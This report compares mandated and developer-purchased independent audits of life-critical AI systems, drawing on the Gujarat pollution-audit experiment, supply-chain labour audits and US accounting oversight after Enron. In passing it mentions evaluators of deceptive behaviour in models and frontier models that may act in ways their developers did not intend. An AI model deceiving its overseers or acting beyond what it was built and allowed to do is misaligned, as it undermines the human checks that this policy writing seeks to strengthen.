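# Government-required independent audits of life-critical AI, compared with audits that developers buy

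## What an audit is, and who can require, choose and pay for it

An independent audit of an AI system checks the system, or the company behind it, against a stated standard or claim. Someone who did not build the system does the audit and reports a conclusion. The case for an audit is strongest where a failure can kill people, as with software that reads medical scans, steers cars or helps to fly aircraft. The company that made the software knows far more about its behaviour than a patient, a passenger or a regulator does, and it earns more when people believe the product is safe. Outsiders therefore have to decide whether to trust what the company says and, if they don't, whom to ask instead.

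Governments require an outside check before some products go on sale and let makers declare their own compliance for others. In much of the AI industry, an outside check happens only if the developer agrees to one. Deciding whether government should require audits of life-critical AI, or whether the audits that developers buy are enough, involves both legal duties and who hires the auditor. A law can require an audit and still let the company choose and pay the auditor.

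### Audits, evaluations, certificates and inspections

People use the word "audit" loosely. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that in a legal provision the word may mean anything from a company's assessment of itself to a rigorous review by independent auditors with access to the data.

Standards bodies define "audit" more precisely. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international glossary for testing and certification, defines it as gathering information about a product, process or organisation and judging objectively how far it meets requirements set beforehand. That is difficult for AI, which has few settled standards. An older definition, which the US standards agency NIST reproduced in *Special Publication 2000-01*, described an audit as a "systematic, independent, documented process". The 2020 edition dropped "independent" from the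 definition and defined independence separately as freedom from another person's or organisation's control or authority. A company's internal audit therefore still counts as an audit under the current international definition, and legislators who want an outside audit have to specify that in the law.

An evaluation tests what a system can do or tends to do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by researchers from auditing groups, universities and think tanks, distinguishes evaluation from verification. Verification means confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. An audit may include both. If a developer lets an outside group test whether a model can help write malware, the test is an evaluation. It becomes an audit, or part of one, when the group compares the result with a standard or with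 the developer's own claims and reports a conclusion.

The scope of the standard matters as much as how carefully the auditor tests against it. NIST gives the example of a coffee pot whose cord meets an electrical safety standard, which gives a buyer no assurance about the heating element. Brundage and colleagues warn of the same mistake in AI. They use the term "abstraction error" for testing a model in isolation and then drawing conclusions about the whole company's risks, including those from systems it uses only internally.

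In certification, a body independent of the maker states that a product meets specified requirements, based on evidence that may come from tests, inspections or audits. When the maker issues the statement itself, it is called self-certification or, in the standards trade, a supplier's declaration of conformity. NIST says such declarations are generally used where a faulty product would do little harm, or where there are suitable penalties and ways to withdraw bad products. A fault in life-critical AI can, by definition, do serious harm, so the case for self-certification there has to rest on penalties and recalls.

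In standards terminology, inspection means examining a product, design or installation against detailed requirements or, with the help of professional judgement, against general ones. Private firms can inspect, but in government inspection public employees do the checking, as US Department of Agriculture employees do with meat and poultry. In accreditation, an authoritative body examines the testers, inspectors or certifiers themselves and attests that they are competent.

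The term "third-party audit" is used in different senses. ISO/IEC call a check first-party when the provider performs it, or hires a consultant to do it and controls the work. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user of the product. Regulators who protect consumers count as second parties because they represent users. The glossary also cautions that these labels don't depend on who signed the contract, so an auditor can take the company's money and still be a third party. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* uses a stricter sense, in which third-party auditors have no contractual relationship with the company and often represent a group that the system affects. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers almost always set the terms of outside evaluations in private, individually negotiated contracts. An evaluator working under such a contract could meet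 the international definition but not Stanford's.

### Which systems put lives at risk

In March 2024, Alan Davidson, then head of the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), told reporters that government should require independent audits of the highest-risk AI systems, such as those that "directly impact physical safety or health" (Roll Call, *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability*, 2024). Systems in medical devices, cars and aircraft clearly meet that test, as does software that controls power, water or other infrastructure on which lives depend.

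Other definitions are broader. *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, 2021) lists financial trading as a life-critical application alongside healthcare and transport, because it counts financial and emotional safety as well as physical safety. NTIA's formal recommendation covered systems that endanger rights as well as safety, which would include software that screens job applicants.

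The most advanced general-purpose models fit less neatly, because they have no single use in which to fail. A model might help someone plan a biological or cyber attack, or it might act in ways its developer did not intend. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine both dangers, as well as theft of the model or users' data and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as dependence and the facilitation of self-harm. They call a model "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available, and the companies that build such models are frontier developers. A second reason to include these companies is that hospitals and carmakers can build products on their models, and an audit of the finished product is only fully credible if someone has also audited the model underneath.

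### Five arrangements

Checks on a maker's safety claims fall into five arrangements, which differ in who requires the check, who chooses the checker, who pays, and who can read the result.

| Arrangement | Who requires the audit | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | Nobody, though the law may demand a declaration | No outside auditor | The maker, for its own tests | The maker keeps the evidence, and a regulator may ask for it |
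| Voluntary purchased audit | No law, though a customer or insurer may insist | The audited company | The audited company | The company, which usually has a large say in what comes out |
| Required purchased audit | The law | The audited company, sometimes from an approved list | The audited company | The company and anyone the law names |
| Assigned audit | The law | A regulator or another outside body | Usually a common fund | The body that assigned the audit, and the company |
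| Government inspection | The law | A public agency, from its own staff | Taxpayers, or industry through fees | The agency, which may publish it |

People tend to overlook that an audit can be both required and purchased, when the law requires the audit and the company buys it from the auditor. Such arrangements exist for ordinary consumer goods. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires independent testing of children's products, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires radio transmitters to be certified by private bodies that it approves. In both schemes, which NIST describes, the manufacturer is the private body's customer. The FCC adds a safeguard after the sale by requiring certifiers to take samples from suppliers or the market, retest them, and report to the agency every year.

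An audit can also fall between required and voluntary. Companies can choose whether to seek the US government's ENERGY STAR label for efficient appliances, but they need independent certification to get it. An insurer or a government purchasing office could likewise require an AI audit of companies that want its coverage or contracts, even without a general law. Six AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House accord of September 2026. That arrangement is closer to voluntary, since no statute compels the companies.

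A legal requirement prevents a company from going without an audit, even if the company still chooses and pays the auditor. When audits are optional, careful developers pay for them and the public remains exposed to the developers that opt out. Brundage and colleagues make this point, even though much of their proposal concerns incentives for adoption. But a requirement alone leaves the company free to go auditor shopping, which means looking for the auditor likely to give the most favourable report. It could even make the shopping worse, because a company that buys an audit only because the law requires it may need only a pass, whereas one trying to win over a wary hospital has some reason to hire a firm the hospital respects. However, one commenter quoted in NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) argued that market incentives probably favour lax audits, if they have any effect at all, and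 that government therefore has a role in strengthening auditors' independence.

In an assigned audit, private specialists still do the work, but the company does not choose them. If government inspectors do the work instead, their agency has the difficult task of hiring and keeping people who understand the technology. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone would have the necessary expertise, staff and speed.

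### The auditor's incentive

A small piece of arithmetic shows why the choice of auditor matters so much. Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault. If the auditor reports it, the client may go elsewhere next year, and other clients may take note. Call the value of that lost business B. If the auditor hides the fault, the business stays, but there is some chance p that someone discovers the false report. The auditor then loses L, which includes fines, damages, perhaps a licence, and the trust of everyone else who relied on its name. The expected cost of the false report is p times L, so honesty is the better financial choice when

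p × L > B

or, put differently, when the chance of discovery exceeds B divided by L. Falco and colleagues expressed the idea in words: licensed auditors could face fines or the loss of the right to practise, and these penalties would ideally outweigh whatever an auditor could gain by falsifying a report.

As an illustration, if B is 2 million dollars and L is 10 million, a 5% chance of discovery gives a false report an expected cost of 500,000 dollars. Honest reporting would cost 2 million, so the incentive fails. Honest reporting costs less only if the chance of discovery is above 20%. At 25%, for instance, the expected cost of a false report is 2.5 million.

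Regulators can raise p with back-checks, in which a second, independent auditor repeats part of the work, and raise L through liability and licensing. They can lower B by assigning auditors. If a regulator picks next year's auditor regardless of what this year's auditor reported, an honest report costs the auditor little. If B falls from 2 million dollars to 200,000, the original 5% chance of discovery is enough, because the expected cost of lying is still 500,000 dollars, which now exceeds the gain.

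Raising L works only up to a point, because an auditor cannot lose more than it has. If a firm is worth 1 million dollars and B is 2 million, dishonesty is profitable even when discovery is certain, however large the legal penalty. The specialist AI evaluators are small. Brundage and colleagues put METR, which tests advanced models, at roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which concentrates on deceptive behaviour in models, at about 15 to 20. In 2021, Falco and colleagues noted that auditors of AI systems faced no legal liability for false or inaccurate reports, which left damage to their reputation as the main deterrent.

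An evaluator can depend on a developer for access as well as fees. Even one funded by charitable grants needs the developer's permission to examine the next model, and Brundage and colleagues describe an implicit pressure on such groups to avoid findings that could endanger their access. Paying evaluators from a common fund would not relieve that pressure by itself. They would also need a right of access that the developer could not withdraw.

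p varies a good deal with the kind of harm. If an auditor conceals a fault in a driver-assistance system, crashes may eventually expose it. If an auditor conceals that a model can help to make a pathogen, there may be no accidents until a very large one, so a regulator can't rely much on events to reveal bad audits of advanced models. Back-checks therefore matter more for these models than for cars.

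The inequality leaves out a lot. Many auditors would report the truth even at a loss, and many wrong reports come from haste or ignorance. Brundage and colleagues mention unconscious bias towards the client, which penalties would not correct, although taking away the client's choice of auditor might. The sign of B can also change. An insurer that will pay for accidents wants an accurate account of the risk, so an auditor working for the insurer may win business by being strict.

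### How the proposal developed

Calls for independent checks on algorithms predate today's chatbots. In a 2016 article Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argued that "some independent oversight will be helpful" as economies, defence and healthcare came to depend on algorithms. In a May 2017 lecture at the Alan Turing Institute in London, he proposed a National Algorithm Safety Board, modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. The new board would review high-stakes programs, disclose how they worked, investigate failures and publish its findings. This plan had little in common with a market in which companies hire their own reviewers. Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated*, which covered the lecture, listed autopilots among the algorithms already in use, and self-driving cars and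 medical diagnosis among those to come. Shneiderman returned to the proposal in a later essay for The Hill, which Maryland Today summarised.

Shneiderman also wrote the 2021 paper with Gregory Falco, an engineer at Johns Hopkins University, and eighteen others. They included people from NASA, the reinsurer Swiss Re and several universities, as well as a former chairman of the transportation safety board. Falco and colleagues proposed that developers assess risks before putting a system into use, that systems keep a log like an aircraft's flight recorder, and that auditors check compliance with local rules. Under the audit rules, a system would either comply or not. Insurers could demand audits before writing a policy, courts could treat them as part of reasonable care, and agencies could require them by regulation. Falco and colleagues did not call for an immediate mandate, because the systems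 were new and regulators were still learning. They preferred to start with incentives, such as tax benefits for companies that showed they had been audited.

Their model was the audit of company accounts, which they judged trustworthy "with the exception of malfeasance and fraud", citing Enron. That exception matters because fraud is much of what the public expects auditors to catch. Brundage and colleagues use the accountants' term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public expects of auditors and the narrower job that auditors accept.

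NTIA brought the idea into US government policy in March 2024 with its *AI Accountability Policy Report*, published after it received more than 1,400 comments. The report described how information about a system supports independent evaluation, which in turn feeds into consequences such as liability and regulation. One of the eight sets of recommendations in the report's summary (NTIA, 2024) was that federal agencies should require independent audits and regulatory inspections of high-risk AI. NTIA advised the President and could not impose the audits itself.

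NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) acknowledged that companies have better access to their own systems and that internal assessment methods were then more mature than external ones. One industry group warned that companies would assess their systems less thoroughly if they were forced to publish the results. NTIA still concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, because people who evaluate their own work may be more forgiving than outsiders.

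Opponents of a mandate complained mainly about the lack of agreed standards and the expense. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre put the cost of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars, while another group replied that this was modest compared with the cost of developing the system. NTIA recorded both views and thought the costs manageable. The expense could be serious for a small company, but it seems unlikely to be decisive for a frontier developer. OpenAI told NTIA that voluntary commitments should suffice on issues such as testing before release. In a statement carried by ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation also preferred voluntary frameworks, arguing that they adapt faster. Omaar wanted American businesses to spend their money on engineers before auditors and lawyers.

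NTIA's recommendation did not specify who should choose the auditor or who should pay. Two years later, Brundage and colleagues considered alternatives to payment by the audited company, including payment by insurers, industry levies and funds run by regulators, but declined to endorse any of them. They found little empirical evidence on how such schemes perform, except for an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

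## Pollution audits in Gujarat: a randomised test

The experiment that Brundage and colleagues cite took place in 2009 and 2010 in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe what happened when the state's pollution regulator let them change the audit rules for about half the factories in a sample and leave the rest alone. The audits covered smoke and waste water rather than software, but the law required one for every factory in the sample, so the experiment compared audits that factories bought themselves with audits that someone else assigned and paid for.

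### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat went to court over industrial waste in the Kharicut, an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court ordered yearly audits of heavily polluting plants, in addition to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board's existing inspections. This history appears in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), the non-profit that supported the experiment. Under the scheme, which began in 1996, the court required the audits, but each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

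Audit teams spent about a day at a plant in each of three seasons. They measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, then sent a report to the plant and the board. The most polluting plants had to use an engineering college or a similar institution as their auditor. The experiment covered only plants in the next tier, which used private firms.

The written rules looked strict. Every audit team needed four members with relevant degrees, and the board recertified teams every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could keep the same client for at most three years in a row. If an auditor filed inaccurate reports, the board could decertify it and void its reports on other plants. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

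Duflo and colleagues inferred from the low prices of audits that auditors often skipped measurements and filled in numbers anyway. Plants and auditors told them that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or roughly $200 to $300. Plants that stayed under the old rules said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while the researchers estimated that properly auditing a textile plant cost around 40,000.

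The board distrusted the reports, so it reviewed them mostly as a formality. An industry association then asked the High Court to scrap the scheme because the board did not act on the reports. The court refused and, according to the Indian legal news site TaxGuru, told the board to follow up on the audits and not let the data "collect dust in the archives of its office".

### What the researchers changed

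The sample consisted of 473 small and medium plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Around nine in ten made textiles. Within each region, the researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to the new rules, for a total of 233 treated plants and 240 control plants.

Each treated plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool that the researchers had raised, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to back-check a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, typically about ten days after the auditor. Auditors knew how likely a back-check was but not where one would happen. The colleges' own audits covered only the most polluting tier of plants, so the colleges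 did not compete with these auditors for clients.

In the first year the rules set no penalty for an inaccurate auditor, though some may have feared losing their place in the scheme. In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy. For each pollutant they calculated

Δ = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

They averaged the results for water and air pollutants separately, then took the mean of the two averages. An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks exactly would score zero. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000. In terms of the earlier inequality, assignment and flat fees lowered the value of pleasing a client, and back-checks raised the chance of discovery.

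Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants. The researchers did not warn the auditors or share these results with the board, so the back-checks could show how accurate the ordinary reports were. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again at 408 plants across both groups.

### What the auditors reported

The results for particulates, the fine solids in chimney smoke, show how the old system worked. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of control plants were within it, but the back-checks found 59% above it. In the auditors' reports, 73% of readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks. A reading just under the limit lets a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean. The back-checks also found more very low readings than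 the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a narrow pass than to measure and document an excellent result.

Across all pollutants, 56% of back-check readings at control plants were within the limits. Auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often, so about 29% of their readings were false passes. At treated plants, this gap was 23 points smaller, a reduction of about 80%. Some false reporting continued after the reform, as auditors of treated plants still reported 39% of particulate readings in the narrow band just under the limit, compared with 14% of back-check readings.

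Self-selection by honest firms can't explain the drop in reported compliance, because it also appeared when the researchers compared each firm with itself. Auditors with spare capacity were free to work for control plants as well, so nine of the 42 audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the first year, and 15 of 34 did so in the second. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new rules than under the old ones, compared with a difference of 15 points across all auditors.

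The same-firm evidence is weaker on the size of the errors, measured as the gap between each auditor's reading and the matching back-check. Control auditors understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average, and the reform reduced this by 0.21 standard deviations. Within the same firm the reduction was 0.15, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.12). Still, the compliance results are hard to reconcile with the idea that Gujarat had a few bad firms that better licensing would have removed, because firms with the same certificates reported differently depending on who had hired them and whether anyone might check.

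The reform did not increase the share of plants that filed audits. In each year, roughly 30% of the plants in both groups submitted none, although the law appeared to require one. Some had closed or disputed that the rule covered them, and others took the risk of not filing. Duflo and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of plant that did not file and reached much the same conclusions about the auditors.

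### What the plants did

Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at treated plants than at control plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which was also too small to distinguish from zero. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution considerably without necessarily becoming compliant, and most of the others changed little.

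A few control plants with extreme readings account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers preferred the uncapped figure because those plants had a history of violations and their other samples were also bad. The fall in pollution is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The evidence on auditors' honesty is stronger. Duflo and colleagues also roughly estimated costs of $1,300 and benefits of $7,300 per plant, but warned that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

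Plants responded in proportion to the penalties they faced. In the year before the study, the board had cited about a quarter of the plants for violations and cut off the utilities of about one in ten. It kept its harshest measures, closure notices and disconnection, mainly for extreme cases. These made up over 70% of its actions when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but under 10% when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, so a moderately dirty plant had little to fear from an honest report.

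AI audits would face the same problem. If an agency learns that a diagnostic system misses tumours but can't restrict its use, the developer loses little beyond its reputation. If the agency acts only on extreme findings, developers have a reason to fix extreme faults and leave moderate ones alone. The regulator in Gujarat could already shut plants down when it received better information, so the experiment provides no evidence of what honest audits achieve when the regulator lacks that power.

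### More inspections by the government

If purchased audits are unreliable, government could send more of its own inspectors instead. The same researchers tested this in a separate experiment in Gujarat at the same time. They doubled the inspection rate for a treatment group and required the board to choose the plants for the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*).

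The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the board chose. When the board decided where to go, it visited half of the plants less than once a year, but might visit the plants it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers used a model of these choices to estimate that the board's targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure comes from simulations fitted to the experiment, not from a direct comparison of two groups of plants.

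The board chose well which plants to inspect, but Duflo and colleagues also found that it knew little about how much individual plants polluted and that better monitoring would lower emissions. Honest audits could supply some of that knowledge, so the two experiments are more compatible than they may seem. Random selection is useful for choosing the auditor, because the company can't shop for one, and for choosing which audits to repeat, because the auditor can't prepare. It is a poor way to decide where to send scarce inspectors. An AI regulator could assign auditors at random and still send the most thorough audits to the systems it worried about most.

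### Which parts of the reform mattered, and which survived

The researchers tested random assignment, central payment, back-checks and pay for accuracy as one package. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. Auditors who are paid more but not checked can keep the extra money or pass some back to the client. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the work.

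There is some weaker evidence on individual parts of the treatment. Reported pollution at treated plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, with no matching jump at control plants. The researchers had not randomised the timing, so something else could have changed that season. They also found tentative signs that auditors reported more accurately at control plants after one of their clients in that group had received a back-check.

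A law that adopted only one part of the Gujarat scheme for AI, such as payment from a common fund, might therefore not achieve the same results. Random assignment also needs enough auditors. In Gujarat, more audit firms volunteered than the experiment could use, whereas the groups that can examine the most advanced AI models are few and small. Duflo and colleagues add that reassigning auditors every year may be wasteful where they need a long time to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing. Auditors probably need longer to learn the business of a frontier AI developer than that of a dye works.

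Gujarat kept only part of the reform. The board's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and on-site back-checks in 2012. The High Court had to agree to the changes because it had created the scheme, and the board adopted the reform only on 23 January 2015, according to 3ie. The board then built assignment and fees into its compliance software. In 2019 3ie found that the on-site back-checks had still not begun and that officials were reading through the reports themselves. A former official said the board had taken up the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. Nobody told 3ie why the back-checks were left out, but it suspected a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

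Staffing was a problem. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, examined the board in *Other important issues*, a chapter of its May 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat. The number of permits the board had granted under the main pollution laws rose from about 21,000 in March 2008 to about 73,500 in March 2020. Yet in February 2018 the state government abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts.

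Random assignment appears to have lasted longer. *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020), a notice from the compliance company Simpliance, says the board would allot auditors "through randomization" for 2020–21. The national auditor's 2022 report still describes the board as assigning auditors every year.

The Comptroller and Auditor General of India checked the quality of audit reports on 26 industrial units for 2017–18 and 2018–19. Only six gave the unit's total load of air emissions, and five of those had calculated it wrongly. Air readings in the reports did not match the board's inspection data, and the public could not see the reports. The state government replied that the legal limits apply to a pollutant's concentration, not its total load. This is a fair answer to the complaint about total load, but it does not explain the mismatched readings.

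These units included power stations, refineries and cement works, so the review can't serve as a follow-up to an experiment on small and medium textile plants. But it shows that a regulator can take the choice of auditor away from companies and still receive poor reports. Without back-checks, the board also lacks the kind of evidence that exposed the false passes.

Other states did less than Gujarat. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) issued a circular offering medium-risk industries an exemption from routine inspection if they filed yearly audits. The board would pick the auditors at random and pay them. But according to 3ie, neither Odisha nor Andhra Pradesh, which had also consulted on the idea, put any change into effect. In 2019 plants there still only had to certify their own compliance once a year. India's environment ministry and NITI Aayog, the national government's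 think tank, had recommended Gujarat's model. Both states, however, lacked the court order and existing body of auditors that Gujarat could build on.

### When there is no true reading

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because two teams with the same equipment could measure the same chimney. Pollution varies from day to day, but it has a true level at any moment, which can be compared with a legal limit. There is no equivalent measurement of whether an AI system is safe. Two competent auditors could run different tests on a model, or run the same tests and disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

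A second team can check some parts of an AI audit. It could rerun a medical system on the same scans and count the tumours the system misses, or confirm that the first auditor ran the tests listed in its report. In one way this is easier than rechecking a chimney, because a developer can preserve the exact version of the software that the auditor examined. Much of the trouble in Gujarat came from auditors who invented numbers, and repeating the tests would expose that in AI audits too. But it can't establish whether the auditor chose the right tests, or whether the scans resemble those of the patients on whom a hospital will use the system.

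Paying auditors for accuracy would be riskier to copy. If a regulator rewarded AI auditors for agreeing with a second team that rechecked their work, an auditor who discovered a danger the second team had missed would look inaccurate and lose money. It would be safer to pay such bonuses only for narrow measurements and judge the rest of the audit another way, perhaps by whether the auditor explained its choices and followed up on warning signs.

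Audits of working conditions are closer to AI audits in this respect, because an auditor has to search a whole factory for many kinds of problem and nobody knows the true total. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried them out between 2004 and 2009 to check whether suppliers followed the labour codes of the brands they supplied. Lives can depend on such audits. Short and colleagues mention a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012, a few weeks before a fire killed hundreds of workers, some of whom were trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows.

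The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. When the supplier or its agent paid for the audit instead of the brand, auditors recorded 8% fewer, or about 5.9. The researchers compared audits of the same factory over time, so lasting differences between factories can't explain the gap. But the payer was not assigned at random, and the researchers included payment as a control variable, not as a hypothesis to test. They also had no back-checks, so fewer recorded violations could mean that auditors overlooked more or that the factory had improved, although interviews suggested that a factory's record did not affect brands' decisions about who paid.

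The effect is in the same direction as in Gujarat but looks much smaller. One likely reason is that these factories had less power over the auditor. Brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, and the same company did every audit in the data. The 8% is therefore closer to an estimate of the effect of payment alone, whereas Gujarat's plants could choose the auditor as well as pay it. If that reading is right, taking away the audited company's choice of auditor matters more than changing who pays. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies measure such different things.

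Besides money, the makeup of the audit team influenced how many violations it recorded. Teams that included a woman recorded 6 to 7% more violations than all-male teams, and auditors with more in-house training also recorded more. Teams recorded 4% fewer when at least one member had audited the factory before. Short and colleagues think returning auditors may grow too friendly with managers, or keep looking at the problems they already know, so they advise clients to insist on rotation. But there is also a case for letting an auditor stay long enough to understand a complicated business. A regulator could get some of both benefits by assigning an audit firm for several years and requiring it to change the people it sends.

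## Company accounts and credit ratings: required audits that the client still buys

Every company whose shares trade on an American stock exchange must have an outside accounting firm check its yearly accounts. The company chooses and pays the firm, so this is a required purchased audit on a very large scale. When accounts are bad, people lose savings and jobs but seldom their lives. Even so, people who propose AI audits borrow from this arrangement more than any other. Falco and colleagues took it as their model, and *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) drew on it in calling for mandatory AI audits by professional auditors under government oversight.

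In the United States, the accounting profession largely policed itself until 2002, and a public body has inspected auditors since then. Companies chose and paid their auditors under both systems, so the history gives some idea of what oversight can achieve when the client still buys the audit.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company, kept debts off its books by placing them in partnerships tied to its executives, and it reported profits it had not made. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, approved the accounts year after year. In November 2001 Enron admitted overstating several years of profits by more than half a billion dollars, and it filed for bankruptcy the next month.

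Andersen was both Enron's auditor and its consultant. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, roughly half of it for work other than the audit. In February 2001, Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep such a risky client. They noted that the fees might reach $100 million a year, and they kept Enron as a client. One of Andersen's accounting specialists had objected to Enron's methods. A few weeks after the meeting, Andersen took him off Enron's business after Enron complained about him.

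Andersen staff shredded Enron documents as an investigation approached, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Another Andersen client, the telecommunications company WorldCom, had by then admitted to an even larger fraud. Erica Williams, who later led the American audit regulator, said that investors lost billions of dollars in the scandals and workers lost their jobs and pensions, CFO Dive reported.

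The prospect of losing its whole business did not deter Andersen, which went on to lose it. Enron's fees were little more than half of one per cent of the firm's worldwide revenue, which was about $9.3 billion in 2001. If we use a year's revenue for both B and L in the earlier inequality, even a 1% chance of discovery should have kept the firm honest. But losing so large a client would have immediately hurt the partners who handled Enron, while most of the losses from a scandal would fall on colleagues in other offices. A penalty on the firm does little unless it reaches the people who sign the report or makes the firm's leaders willing to overrule them.

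### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed and what it left alone

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board is a non-profit corporation that answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. Any firm that audits an American public company must register with the board. The board sets auditing standards, inspects firms, and can fine them or bar them from auditing these companies.

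The Act also stopped auditors from selling their audit clients some other services, such as bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial systems. They may still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves. The Act put this committee, made up of directors who are independent of the company's managers, in charge of hiring, paying and supervising the auditor. Larger companies must also obtain the auditor's opinion on their internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in the accounts.

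The company still chooses and pays the auditor. An audit committee has better reasons than a chief executive to want the truth, because it acts for the shareholders, whom false accounts can ruin. The comparison with AI is weakest here, because the patients whose tumours diagnostic software might miss are not the developer's shareholders. A committee of independent directors could serve the shareholders faithfully and still prefer an auditor who asked few questions about patients.

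Sarbanes-Oxley dealt only partly with long relationships between auditors and clients. It requires the partner in charge of an audit to hand over after five years, but the firm can stay indefinitely. Andersen had audited Enron for about 16 years. Congress asked its research agency, the General Accounting Office, whether companies should have to change firms too. In 2003 the agency advised against requiring this yet, citing the extra cost and the loss of the departing auditor's knowledge. The PCAOB reopened the question in 2011, the House of Representatives voted in 2013 to forbid such a rule, and the board dropped the idea.

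The European Union, by contrast, has since 2016 required listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, though member states may allow longer if the company invites competing bids. A fixed end date lowers B, because an auditor in its final year has no more audit fees from that client to protect. But the company still picks the successor, and a firm with a reputation for strictness may find it harder to win the next contract.

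### What a "deficiency" is

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and the rest at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose audits mainly by risk, with some picked at random, and usually examine only the riskier parts of each one. The most quoted figure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means the auditor issued its opinion without having gathered enough suitable evidence to support it.

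An audit can therefore be deficient even when the accounts are right. The board's report on Deloitte, one of the four dominant audit firms, says a deficiency "does not necessarily mean" the accounts are materially misstated (PCAOB, 2026). The deficiency rate also doesn't estimate the share of all audits that are deficient, because inspectors look for audits likely to have problems. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) says the findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

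PCAOB inspections also differ from the back-checks used in Gujarat, because inspectors mostly check whether the auditor's work supports its conclusion and don't audit the company again. This method is easier to apply to AI, where there is often no true reading for a second team to recheck. An inspector could still find that an auditor had declared a model safe after testing it in only one language, or had accepted the developer's figures without checking them.

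### Whether inspecting auditors improves audits

The effect of inspections is hard to measure within the United States because every firm that audits public companies is subject to them. Foreign companies that list their shares in the United States can use auditors from their home countries, and some governments have refused to let PCAOB inspectors in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not.

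Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect warned more often that a client might not survive, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls, than auditors it could not inspect. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. These differences appeared both in countries with their own audit regulator and in countries without one. The two groups of auditors had not differed observably before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the countries admitting inspectors already had better auditors. But governments did not decide at random whether to admit inspectors, so other changes in those countries could explain part of the gap.

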